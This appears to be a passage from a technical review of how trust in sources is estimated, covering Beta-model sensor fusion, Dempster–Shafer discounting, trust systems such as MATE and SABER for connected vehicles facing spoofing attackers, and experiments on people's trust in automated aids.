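For yes-or-no detectors, the reliability in the formula can be estimated directly from the Beta model. A detector with a Beta(α, β) distribution has an estimated reliability of α/(α + β), so its weight is log(α/β). This weight is exact when each detector reports once and the records are independent. Several reports on one claim from the same detector need the correction derived earlier.

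For numerical readings, the role of θ is less obvious because reliability and noise are different properties. Müller and colleagues give the example of a roadside unit that helps a car merge into traffic its own sensors cannot detect. The unit may describe a gap between two vehicles very precisely, but the low variance is useless if a faulty sensor has missed a third vehicle in that gap. Variance describes how much a working sensor's readings scatter around the truth, while reliability, for a sensor of this kind, is the probability that it is working.

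One way to use both is to treat each reading as either a normal measurement or a value unrelated to the truth. Suppose the first rangefinder is certainly working, the second works with probability 0.75, and a faulty reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 metres. If the second reads 14, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that it is working to 0.92, since a fault would seldom produce a value so close to the first rangefinder's 10. The estimate is then 10.7. If the second reads 30, the probability that it is working drops almost to zero and the estimate stays at 10. Inverse-variance weighting would have moved the estimate to 14, because it gives a reading the same weight whatever its value.

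### Dempster–Shafer discounting

Engineers who want to distinguish a wrong sensor from an uninformative one often use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets them leave some belief unassigned. If a sensor with reliability 0.6 reports "no", discounting assigns 0.6 to "no" and leaves the other 0.4 unassigned. The Beta model would assign that 0.4 to "yes". To combine sensors, the engineer multiplies their assignments, discards the part where they contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add to one.

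For the three detectors, the methods give these results:

| Method | Yes | No | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds fusion | 0.80 | 0.20 | none |
| Discounting with reliabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Discounting with reliabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Most of the disagreement between the first two rows arises because the methods interpret the reliability numbers differently. In discounting, a reliability of 0.6 is the chance that the sensor is informative. A sensor that is informative with probability 0.2 and otherwise guesses is right 0.2 + 0.4 = 60 per cent of the time, so the matching values for the three detectors are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. With these values, discounting puts the probability of yes between 0.72 and 0.90, depending on how the engineer divides the unassigned part. An equal split gives 0.81.

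An engineer who puts a Beta mean directly into the discounting formula will therefore give weak sensors too much influence. A detector no better than a coin toss has an estimated reliability of 0.5. Three such detectors will all agree by chance one time in four, and discounting would then assign their answer a belief of 0.875, while log-odds fusion would give them no weight.

The two methods also differ in how they handle a sensor that is always wrong. Log-odds fusion reverses its reports, while discounting with a reliability of zero ignores them. Reversing makes sense if a detector's output is wired backwards, but not if a camera has its lens cap on, in which case its reports should be ignored. For positions and distances, ignoring is usually better, because learning that a wall is not 14 metres away barely narrows down where it is. Discounting thus treats a bad sensor much as Bovens and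 Hartmann treated a bad witness, as a source whose reports are unrelated to the truth.

### Second-hand reports about a source

A member of a sensor network or marketplace may have little experience with many of its sources. The member can ask other members about them, but those members' reports may also be wrong. Researchers had simulated this problem with Beta distributions well before the recent work on vehicles.

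Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, gives the example of a software agent that wants to buy web content. One supplier has served it well in all three of their dealings, which with a flat prior gives an estimated reliability of 0.8. Because three dealings are little evidence, the buyer asks three other agents about the supplier. They report 15 successes and 46 failures, 4 successes and 1 failure, and 3 successes and no failures. Adding these counts to a flat prior gives Beta(23, 48), with a mean of 0.32, so the buyer would choose a different supplier whose estimated reliability is 0.61. But the agent that reported 46 failures competes with the first supplier and is lying.

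Teacy's model, TRAVOS, checks what happened after the same witness gave similar opinions in the past. When the competitor had put a supplier's success rate between 0.2 and 0.4, 11 of the 15 dealings that followed were successful. Starting from a flat prior, the probability that the true rate lies between 0.2 and 0.4 is only 0.005. TRAVOS uses this probability as the weight of the new opinion, and the lower the weight, the closer it moves the opinion to a flat distribution. The competitor's 61 dealings therefore count for almost nothing, while the other two witnesses get weights of 0.78 and 0.74. The supplier's estimated reliability is then 0.74, and the buyer chooses it.

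Teacy compared TRAVOS with a version of the Beta reputation system that ignores any opinion far from the average. Each simulated buyer used only the opinions of 20 witnesses to judge 101 suppliers, whose true success rates ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Some witnesses were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied by reporting one minus the rate they had observed.

When the witnesses included liars, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than its rival's. It also shrank as buyers gained experience of the witnesses, while the rival's error stayed the same because the rival model did not learn from that experience. If all 20 witnesses lied, both models had larger errors than a buyer who always guessed 0.5, though TRAVOS's error was smaller than its rival's. The rival did slightly better only when every witness was noisy and the buyer had fewer than ten past dealings with each.

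These results favour judging witnesses by their record over judging them by whether they agree with the majority. TRAVOS can do this only because buyers eventually find out how each supplier performs. It also ignores a witness that always reports one minus the true rate, even though that witness is perfectly informative once the buyer knows its habit. Teacy's later model, TRAVOS-C, can use consistently biased opinions as long as they still vary with the supplier's behaviour.

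### MATE: agreement in place of verified outcomes

Cars that share what they detect often have no verified outcomes. A car approaching a junction may receive a report of a vehicle hidden behind a lorry and have to act before anyone can check the report. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* describes MATE, the multi-agent trust estimator that Hallyburton and Pajic designed for this situation. It uses agreement with trusted agents in place of verification.

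In the MATE system, agents (cars and fixed roadside sensors) follow nearby objects and send the results to a central computer, which combines them into a shared list of objects, called tracks. MATE keeps a Beta distribution for each agent and each track, and the mean of each distribution is the "trust" in that agent or track. Trust in a track is the degree of belief that the object exists.

For each agent, MATE compares the objects it reported with the shared tracks that it should have been able to see:

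- If the agent reported the object, the track receives a value of 1, with the agent's trust as the confidence. The agent receives a value equal to the track's trust.
- If the agent should have seen the object but did not report it, the track receives a value of 0, again with the agent's trust as the confidence. The agent receives a value of one minus the track's trust.
- If the object was out of the agent's sight, neither receives anything.

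MATE splits each observation's confidence between α and β according to the observation's value. When the value goes to an agent, the confidence is one minus the variance of the track's distribution. MATE traces the paths of an agent's laser pulses to work out what the agent could see, so that a car does not lose trust for missing something behind a lorry.

Suppose four agents have a trust of 0.8 each, and one of them reports a car that the other three should see but do not report. The new track starts at Beta(1, 1). The reporting agent adds 0.8 to α and the other three together add 2.4 to β, which gives Beta(1.8, 3.4) and a trust of 0.35. MATE then updates the agents, giving the reporting agent a value of 0.35 and the others 0.65, all with a confidence of 0.96.

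Suppose also that all four agents report nine real cars, each with a track trust of 0.95. If every later observation arrived in the same proportions, the agent with the phantom car would settle at a trust of 0.89 and the others at 0.92. The gap is small because the agent's nine correct reports outweigh its false one.

MATE therefore gives extra weight to negative evidence. When a value falls below a set threshold, MATE multiplies the addition to β by a factor called the negativity bias. With a threshold of 0.5 and a bias of 10, the agent with the phantom car would settle at 0.57, and the others would stay at 0.92. Hallyburton and Pajic include the threshold because a bias of 9 applied to every value would turn a clearly favourable value of 0.9 into equal amounts of positive and negative evidence.

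The bias means that MATE's trust is no longer an estimate of reliability. With a bias of 10, if other agents fully confirm nine in ten of an agent's reports and fully contradict the tenth, its trust would settle at 0.47. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that the weighted update departs from the Bayesian one but defend it, arguing that trust should be slow to build and quick to lose. That may be good security policy, but an engineer should not use this trust value in the log-odds formula, because any value below one half would reverse the agent's reports.

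Between readings, MATE can change a distribution by any of three rules, alone or in combination. The table shows the effect of each rule on an agent at Beta(18, 2), with a step one tenth of the way to a target.

| Rule | What moves | Result | Trust | Evidence count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior interpolation | α and β move towards the original prior, here Beta(1, 1) | Beta(16.3, 1.9) | 0.896 | 18.2 |
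| Expectation | The mean moves towards 0.5 | Beta(17.2, 2.8) | 0.860 | 20 |
| Variance | The evidence count moves towards a target, here 2 | Beta(16.4, 1.8) | 0.900 | 18.2 |

Hallyburton and Pajic want uncertainty to grow when no evidence arrives. The expectation rule moves trust in the agent towards one half but keeps the evidence count at 20, so new evidence changes trust no faster than before. The variance rule has the opposite limitation. It lets new evidence change trust more easily, but trust in an agent that nobody has observed for an hour stays the same.

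Finally, MATE uses trust in the fusion itself. It flags tracks with low trust instead of deleting them, so it can keep using them to judge agents. It also multiplies the Kalman gain for each agent's readings by that agent's trust, raised to an adjustable power. With a trust of 0.5 and a power of 1, the gain of 0.2 in the rangefinder example would fall to 0.1, and the reading of 14 would move the estimate to 10.4 instead of 10.8. This helps against an attacker who shifts a real object's position a little at a time, which a test for absurd readings might not detect. But a wild reading still does some harm. At the same trust, a reading of 30 would move the estimate to 12. The scaling also depends on each agent's absolute trust rather than its trust relative to the others, so if all agents have a trust of 0.5, the filter follows a turning car more slowly.

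### Tests at simulated intersections

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA, a driving simulator that reproduces physics and sensor readings. They recorded busy city junctions with several agents, then altered the agents' detections to imitate attacks. They chose the settings by running several thousand randomly configured versions of the system on hundreds of attacked recordings. They then fixed the settings and examined three more cases in detail, each with four agents and seven or eight other road users.

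The tracking error score combines errors in position with penalties for missing or false objects. In the first case, an attacker made one agent report stationary objects that did not exist. This raised the error of the shared picture, and using MATE removed 94 per cent of that increase.

In the second case, two of the four agents reported false objects that wandered at random. These agents' own error scores rose from about 1.2 to over 7, and MATE removed 76 per cent of the increase in the shared picture's error. Trust by agreement worked even with half the agents compromised, probably because the two attackers did not invent the same objects in the same places, so up to three agents could contradict each false report. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that attackers who coordinated could confirm each other's false objects.

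In the third case, an attacker deleted two real objects from one agent's reports. The shared picture was barely affected even without MATE, because the other agents could see the missing objects. MATE still quickly lowered its trust in the compromised agent.

Hallyburton and Pajic describe MATE as detecting compromised agents with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. The figure measures how close the trust values were to their ideals, 1 for an honest agent and 0 for a compromised one, rather than the share of agents classified correctly. An honest agent with a trust of 0.87 scores 87 per cent, as does a compromised one with a trust of 0.13. In the first case, the average was 87 per cent for agents and 92 per cent for tracks. Three chosen scenes are too few to show how often MATE would wrongly assign low trust to an honest agent in ordinary traffic.

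### Judging agents by agreement

The more serious difficulty is that MATE uses agents to judge tracks and tracks to judge agents. If three of the four agents in the earlier example had colluded to report the phantom car, its track would have had a trust of 0.65, and the honest agent that failed to report it would have received a value of 0.35. MATE would have treated that agent exactly as it treated the liar, giving its vote less weight in the next frame. *GLST* (2026), another defence for vehicles that share sensor data, starts by scoring agents on how closely their data resemble everyone else's. This first score has the same weakness when used alone, because colluding attackers with similar false data can raise each other's scores.

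With only two equally trusted agents, the method cannot tell which is right when they disagree. If both have a trust of 0.8 and one reports an object that the other denies, the track stays at 0.5 and both agents receive a value of 0.5. This adds equally to α and β, so it pulls both agents' trust towards one half and raises their evidence counts, even though the disagreement doesn't show who is right. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that MATE is ineffective where few agents overlap. They also leave for later work attackers that misreport what they can see, which might let them escape blame for a missing object.

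To make the calculation feasible, MATE treats the trust distributions as independent, even though trust in each agent depends on the tracks it reported and trust in each track depends on the agents. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that if MATE wrongly assigns low trust to a track, it may then lower its trust in a good agent that reported it. This shortcut resembles Laputa's separate storage of beliefs about a claim and a source, and it can lead to the same overconfidence. The problem may be worse in MATE because the sensors deliver ten readings a second. A phantom car that persists for three seconds yields thirty contradictions, which MATE counts as thirty separate mistakes.

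The trust values have also not been proven to converge to the correct values. MATE updates tracks and agents in turn, as Gibbs sampling does when it draws random values for each group of unknowns while holding the others fixed. Gibbs sampling converges when the distribution it samples from stays the same, but an attack can start at any time and change that distribution. MATE also makes one update per frame instead of drawing repeated samples, so the standard proof would not cover it even if no agent ever changed. Hallyburton and Pajic report that the values converged consistently over short periods in their experiments.

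One way to avoid this circularity is to add evidence that does not depend on the agents under suspicion. Müller and colleagues propose hidden observers, specially trusted agents that listen and take measurements but send nothing until they notice misconduct. They can settle a dispute when the agents are evenly split, and attackers cannot tell whether one is present. However, observers are expensive, and someone has to establish that they are trustworthy.

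*CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) relies instead on what each vehicle can see for itself. A vehicle votes for or against another only if its own sensors cover the place in question, and otherwise abstains. A central authority collects these votes and decides which vehicles others should trust. Vehicles that lose its trust can keep sending data, which others check but do not use, so they can regain it. The authority bans a vehicle only after receiving votes against it in two separate periods, to avoid counting one incident twice. It also limits how often one vehicle can vote against others, to make false accusations harder.

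In traffic simulations of two cities, CATS let through on average about 230 times fewer bad messages than the alternatives, but it blocked about four times as many good ones. The votes are closer to verified outcomes than MATE's agreement scores are. However, they are only as good as the voters' sensors, and they provide no evidence about objects that only one vehicle can see, where sharing is most useful.

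### Later tests and real sensor data

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested MATE again on OPV2V, a simulated data set in which several connected cars share what they detect. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, they compared it with SABER, their own system of separate records for each agent and object. An attacker behaved normally for ten frames, then hid a real object or invented one for the next ten. These are the results when the attacker targeted a single object:

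| Attack | System | Attackers flagged | Honest agents flagged | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an object | MATE | 97% | 15% | 0.94 |
| Hiding an object | SABER | 90% | 3% | 0.98 |
| Inventing an object | MATE | 11% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Inventing an object | SABER | 100% | 6% | 0.96 |

Separation is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker has a lower trust score than a randomly chosen honest agent, so 0.5 is no better than chance. MATE separated attackers from honest agents well when the attackers hid objects, but almost no better than chance when they invented them. MATE flagged only 15 per cent of attackers even when each one invented three objects.

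This conflicts with MATE's good results against false objects in CARLA. The attacks in this test were probably harder to detect, since they involved few objects and lasted only ten frames. A rival system's designers also chose the test, including the threshold for flagging. But their explanation of the failure follows from how MATE works. An invented object lacks the history of support from other agents that a hidden real object has, and the attacker's own reports help make the invented object credible. In the earlier example, excluding the reporting agent's vote would have lowered trust in the phantom car from 0.35 to 0.23.

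SABER leaves out an agent's own reports, past and present, when it judges that agent. It also weights each piece of evidence by how far the other agents' combined belief is from one half, so a tie between equally trusted agents adds nothing. When the researchers put an agent's own reports back in, the share of attackers that SABER flagged fell from 90 to 6 per cent when attackers hid objects and from 100 per cent to zero when they invented them. Part of this fall came from a general rise in scores. With a new threshold, this version could again catch at least 90 per cent of attackers, but it flagged more honest agents than the full system did.

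Making MATE stricter did not solve the problem. With its negativity bias multiplied by four, it flagged 36 per cent of the attackers who invented objects, but also 32 per cent of honest agents. SABER may miss attacks that last only one or two frames or that keep switching targets, and it cannot settle a dispute between an attacker and a single honest witness with a similar record.

If attackers are rare, most flagged agents can be honest, just as most alarms from a good threat detector can be false. Suppose one agent in a thousand hides an object. At the rates in the table, MATE would flag that agent and about 145 honest ones. SABER would flag about 35 honest ones and have a 90% chance of flagging the attacker. Reducing an agent's influence, as MATE does through the Kalman gain, is then safer than excluding it.

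False alarms were more common on real sensor data than in simulation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, ran MATE on the simulated data set OPV2V and on V2X-Real, a data set of laser scans recorded on real roads. With the same object detector and no attack, MATE flagged an honest vehicle in 12.9 per cent of the simulated runs and 27.8 per cent of the real ones. They attribute the difference to noisier detections and to errors in matching objects across vehicles and frames, both of which create unintended disagreements. The real scenes also differed in other ways, including the number of vehicles, so noise may not explain the whole gap. They also found that an attacker can provoke honest disagreement and so reduce the trust placed in an honest vehicle.

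Wrongly excluding a vehicle makes detection less accurate. When Liu and colleagues removed one honest vehicle from the group in every frame in OPV2V, average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the system finds objects, fell by between 5 and 11 points, depending on the detection system. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that corrupting the data from one partner lowered average precision by only 0.7 points, because data from the other viewpoints outweighed it. Two defences that screened partners by trust lowered it by 13 to 21 points, mostly by suppressing useful information from honest partners. The corruption was not aimed at any particular object, and an attack designed to fool the detector could do more damage, so the comparison does not show that such defences are never worthwhile.

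In the same work, trust scores separated good partners from bad better when they were based on agreement with fixed infrastructure than with the vehicle's own view. The separation was 0.785 with infrastructure as the reference, even when the vehicle had a poor estimate of its own position. With the vehicle's own view, it was 0.685, and it fell to 0.651 when the position estimate was poor. A vehicle that has its own position wrong will misplace the objects that other vehicles report, and may lower its trust in those vehicles because of the mismatch.

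Agreement is a better guide to reliability among sensors on one machine, where none is hostile, than among vehicles that might collude, because a faulty sensor's readings are not deliberately made to match the others. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2023), in *To Fuse or Not to Fuse*, built a system that chooses which of a drone's sensors to use at each moment by looking for a consensus among them. Satellite positioning, for instance, may be good in the open but poor beside a large structure. They found this selection more robust and accurate than using every sensor all the time, and demonstrated the reliability measures on real flights between indoors and outdoors and during a bridge inspection.

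For shared driving data, Liu and colleagues propose that each vehicle first apply the trust test to its own detections and mark any region where the result is doubtful. The other vehicles then leave that region out when they update their trust. On the real recordings, this change meant that MATE flagged the honest vehicle in 16.7 per cent of unattacked runs, down from 27.8 per cent. A dishonest vehicle could also mark a region to avoid losing trust, but the others would then ignore what it reported there.

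## Experiments on people's trust in automation

Engineers write the rule that a vehicle uses to lower its trust in another vehicle, but psychologists have to infer from a drone operator's words and actions how she lowers her trust in a detector. They usually give people an imperfect aid, show them how each trial turns out, and ask them to rate their trust throughout.

### Before the Beta model

Lee and Moray published an early experiment on trust in automation in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply on trials 26 and 40, when a pump responded incorrectly.

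Lee and Moray described these ratings with a time-series model in which trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. They also suggested that operators choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the controller against confidence in their own skill. Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less.

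Xu and Dudek's *OPTIMo* (2015) treats each person's trust as a hidden quantity that a computer estimates from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour, such as how often she takes over. This reduces the need to interrupt her with questions about her trust.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how much a single success or failure by an automated aid changes people's trust in it. Seventy-five people memorised pictures. In each of 40 trials, they then picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from the aid, and picked again. They learned whether their final answer was right, which also revealed whether the aid had been right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

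| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures moved trust about three times as far as successes. The plain Beta model predicts much the same ratio without giving failures extra weight, so the ratio alone is not evidence that people do. In the model, a success moves the mean a fraction of the way to 1 and a failure moves it the same fraction of the way to 0, so at a mean of 0.75 the fall is three times the rise. More generally, if an aid is right 80 per cent of the time and trust in it has stopped drifting, the average fall after a failure must be four times the average rise after a success, whatever rule people follow.

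The other differences in the table are harder to reconcile with the model, which treats all successes alike, but some may still be reasonable. For example, a correct recommendation added more trust when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. The pictures that participants got wrong were probably harder, and a correct recommendation on a harder picture is better evidence of the automation's ability.

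An error by the aid also lowered trust more when the participant ended up with the wrong answer (5.0 points against 3.7), which Yang and colleagues call outcome bias. But participants who gave up a correct answer to follow the aid may have trusted it more at that moment. In the Beta model, trust falls after a failure in proportion to its current level, so this higher trust could explain part of the gap.

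### Guo and Yang's model and its test

Guo and Yang wanted a model that would reproduce three earlier findings: trust carries over from one moment to the next, failures usually move it more than successes, and it settles with experience. The standard update adds one to α after a success and one to β after a failure. Guo and Yang let the amounts differ:

after a success, new α = α + w_s

after a failure, new β = β + w_f

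Predicted trust is still α/(α + β). Each person has their own four parameters: the two weights and the starting values of α and β.

For example, a person at Beta(150, 50) has a trust of 0.75. If successes have a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50, one success raises her trust to 0.77 and one failure lowers it to 0.60. If she has seen much more of the aid and is at Beta(1500, 500), a failure lowers her trust only to 0.73. In Lee and Moray's linear model, a fault has the same immediate effect regardless of how much experience she has with the aid, and predicted trust can fall outside the scale.

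The model treats each rating as a random draw from the person's current Beta distribution. Multiplying all four numbers by ten would leave predicted trust unchanged but make the predicted ratings less scattered. The fitted α and β therefore depend on how steady a person's ratings are as well as how slowly they change. They do not measure how much evidence she thinks she has, so the large weights do not mean that she counts one success as twenty.

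Guo and Yang tested the model on the drone experiment described earlier, in which 39 people each gave 100 trust ratings. Participants steered the drones with a joystick while searching the drones' photographs for threats, and could see only one of the two displays at a time.

Guo and Yang tested the model on each of the 39 participants in turn, a method called leave-one-out testing. They used the other 38 to learn which values of the model's four parameters are common. They then fitted the model to the remaining participant's first ten ratings, updated it with one rating in every ten after that, and predicted the rest. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

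| Model | Average error | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model with two weights | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Lee and Moray's time-series model, adapted | 0.101 | 0.052 |
| OPTIMo, adapted | 0.139 | 0.080 |

The comparison is a little unfair to OPTIMo. Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' performance and the trust ratings, so OPTIMo lacked the data on people's behaviour that it normally uses. They also did not report how accurately repeating a person's last rating would predict the next one, which would be a useful baseline because trust changes slowly.

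The model needs regular trust ratings to stay accurate. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every 2 trials and 0.085 with one every 25. Lengthening the initial training from 5 ratings to 40 helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. Designers who want a robot to act on a person's estimated trust therefore have to keep collecting ratings from that person, at least occasionally.

Guo and Yang then sorted the participants into three types by how well the model fitted them and how much they trusted the drones on average. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" had ratings that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. The name "Bayesian decision makers" is too strong, because a person with unequal weights is not updating by Bayes' theorem, and Guo and Yang put people in that group because the model fitted them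 well.

The data came from an experiment that Yang and others published in 2017. Guo and Yang also took the finding that trust settles from that experiment, so the good fit doesn't independently confirm it. The model has no decay factor, and the experiment reveals little about whether people discount old evidence, because the drones' reliability was constant and the session lasted about an hour.

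### Where trust settles

After n reports from an aid with reliability θ, a person has seen about nθ successes and n(1 − θ) failures. Her α is then about α₀ + nθw_s and her β about β₀ + n(1 − θ)w_f, where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values. As n grows, the starting values stop mattering and her trust approaches

θw_s/(θw_s + (1 − θ)w_f)

With equal weights, trust settles at θ, the aid's reliability. With unequal weights, it settles at a different value for any aid that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and more experience does not correct the difference. Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures in an illustration. Someone with those weights who works with a 90 per cent reliable aid will settle at 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78. She would be under-trusting the aid even if the model predicted her ratings perfectly.

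The table compares the formula with the average ratings that Yang and colleagues collected after the last of their 40 trials.

| Reliability of the aid | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, weights 20 and 50 | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Long-run trust, expressed as odds, equals the odds that the aid is right multiplied by w_s/w_f, the weight of a success relative to that of a failure. If the final ratings had fully settled, a failure would have weighed 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 times as much as a success in the three groups. These ratios are better evidence of extra weight on failures than the size of the individual steps. Heavier weight on failures also improves resolution over this range, so the ratings of the 70 and 90 per cent aids differ by 25 points although their reliability differs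 by only 20.

These ratios depend on treating a trust rating as a probability. Right after the experiment, the same participants filled in two standard trust questionnaires. Those with the 80 per cent reliable aid, who had rated their trust at 74, averaged 54 on one and 56 on the other. Using these scores instead would raise the weight of a failure from 1.4 successes to more than three. Because the result depends so much on the wording of the question, it is hard to say how far people under-trust an aid.

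### Is the extra weight a mistake?

One argument for giving failures more weight is that they often do more harm than successes do good. In an experiment reported in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), participants sent robots to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital. A successful delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100. Participants could instead steer the robot by hand for a guaranteed 30 points.

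Compared with steering by hand, sending the robot alone gains 20 points if it succeeds and loses 130, or 6.5 times as much, if it fails. Sending it alone is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 6.5 times as often as it fails, which requires a reliability of about 0.87. At that reliability, someone who gives a failure 6.5 times the weight of a success will have a long-run trust of exactly one half. That person can therefore use the robot whenever their trust in it exceeds one half.

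But her trust would no longer be an estimate of reliability. It would mislead her in a job where failures did less harm, and if she also demanded higher trust before risking a harmful error, she would count the harm twice. It is safer to estimate θ first and consider the harm when deciding whether to rely on the robot. However, people rating their "trust" may have been reporting an attitude in Lee and See's sense rather than estimating θ, and a harmful failure is clearly relevant to that attitude.

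A failure can also be a sign that something has broken. The pump in Lee and Moray's plant had developed a fault, so a large drop in trust was sensible. A large drop is harder to defend for Guo and Yang's drones, whose reliability stayed the same for all 100 trials, although participants could not be sure of that.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could vary the harm a failure causes while holding reliability constant, and ask participants both how much they trust the aid and how likely it is to be right next time. The extra weight would look like a reasonable response to harm if the amount of harm changed only the trust rating, and like a bias if it also changed the stated probability.

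### What a robot says after a failure

Mangalindan and colleagues tested whether what a robot said after a failed delivery could limit the loss of trust. The robot gave a short explanation, a longer one that described a repair, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it was at fault. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model in which a person's trust is either high or low, and inferred that state mainly from whether the person sent the robot out alone.

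| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |

Denial preserved trust best. The long explanation restored trust more often than the other responses, but a single success restored it about twice as often as the long explanation did. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials.

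The differences between messages are quite uncertain. The analysis used 16 people with 60 trials each, and the robots succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Even if everyone had always sent the robot alone, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. The robots always said something after a failure, so the experiment did not test whether any of the messages works better than silence.

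In the Beta model, a message should change how much a failure lowers trust only if the message helps predict future reports. "A staff member has cleaned the lens" would be a good reason to discount a failure if it were true and dirty lenses were the usual problem. But the success rate in the experiment stayed at 75 per cent whatever the robots said, so participants who believed the problem was solved were mistaken.

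They were also likely to lose points. At 75 per cent, sending the robot alone earned 12.5 points on average, compared with 30 for steering it by hand. When the model placed participants in the high-trust state, they sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and 91 per cent of complex ones. In the low-trust state, they did so about half the time. Repairing trust here meant persuading people to rely on the robot when they would have earned more, on average, by steering it themselves.

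### Types of people

Later researchers checked whether Guo and Yang's three types would appear again. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, gave 130 people a similar task with a worse detector, right between 62 and 70 per cent of the time. They found 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. The average fitted values show how different the groups are:

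| Type | Starting α | Starting β | w_s | w_f | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 231.93 | 128.35 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.057 |
| Disbeliever | 71.78 | 335.22 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.064 |
| Oscillator | 3.83 | 3.47 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.243 |

Across all 130 people, failures had more weight than successes (2.57 against 1.64). The 25 disbelievers account for this difference. Among the Bayesian decision makers, successes had slightly more weight. If that holds up, it may be only a minority of people who weigh failures more heavily, not people in general.

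The weights are also tiny compared with the starting values. With the average numbers for a Bayesian decision maker and a detector that is right 66 per cent of the time, trust would rise only from 0.64 to 0.66 over the whole experiment. Averages can hide larger individual changes, but a low error is less impressive if many people's ratings hardly changed. For an oscillator, the same calculation gives almost constant trust, so the model accounts for the swings only as noise.

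A single reliability figure also hides the difference in accuracy between the detector's alarms and its "clear" signals. In the 62 per cent condition, the detector gave 8 hits, 36 false alarms, 54 correct rejections and 2 misses, so its alarms were right only 18 per cent of the time and its "clear" signals 96 per cent of the time. A participant who reported very low trust may have been thinking of the alarms, in which case her trust was well calibrated. Chung and Yang acknowledge that their model does not distinguish hits from correct rejections, or misses from false alarms.

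Disbelievers checked the photographs themselves in 78 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent for Bayesian decision makers. This agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that people monitor trusted automation less. The extra checking lowered disbelievers' scores on the steering task and did not significantly improve their scores for detecting threats, perhaps because it slowed them down. All participants learned the true answer after every trial, so even those who checked less received all the evidence, much of which they would miss outside a laboratory.

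Chung and Yang also tried to predict people's types from their personalities and attitudes. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation, while oscillators were more extraverted and reported more positive moods. A decision tree using seven such traits was right 70 per cent of the time. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would be right equally often in the full sample, but it would miss every disbeliever and oscillator. The tree correctly identified 88 per cent of the disbelievers and all the oscillators in its test group, which had only about 26 people. Chung and Yang chose the seven traits from 28 using data from everyone, including the test group, which probably makes the tree look more accurate than it is.

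The number of types depends partly on the method. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) tracked people's trust in an automated car from one intersection to the next. Their trust typically fell sharply when they first saw the car drive badly and recovered gradually if it then drove well. Chung and Yang report that this study sorted people into two groups, "confident" and "skeptical". The confident group started with higher trust, lost it more slowly and regained more of it. Clustering methods will divide almost any set of people into groups, so it is unclear whether these are distinct types or parts of a continuous range.

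### Teams of people and machines

An operator can also change her trust in a drone because of what a colleague says about it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model to cover this. When a person works with a drone herself, the update is much as before, with the weights multiplied by the drone's share of correct and incorrect answers in that session. When a teammate reports his trust in a drone, she compares it with her own. If his is higher, she adds to α

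coefficient × her trust in the teammate × (his trust − her trust)

Someone whose trust in a drone is modeled as Beta(6, 4) trusts it at 0.6, the mean of that distribution. Her teammate, whom she trusts at 0.9, reports trusting the drone at 0.8. With a coefficient of 10, she adds 10 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 1.8 to α, and her trust rises to about 0.66. If his trust in the drone were lower than hers, she would add the corresponding amount to β instead.

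This describes social influence more than it gives a rule for combining evidence. If the teammate had also reported 0.6, nothing would change, although his separate experience ought to make her more confident in her estimate. If he repeated his 0.8 without using the drone again, she would move towards him a second time based on the same evidence. The model also assumes that teammates report their trust honestly.

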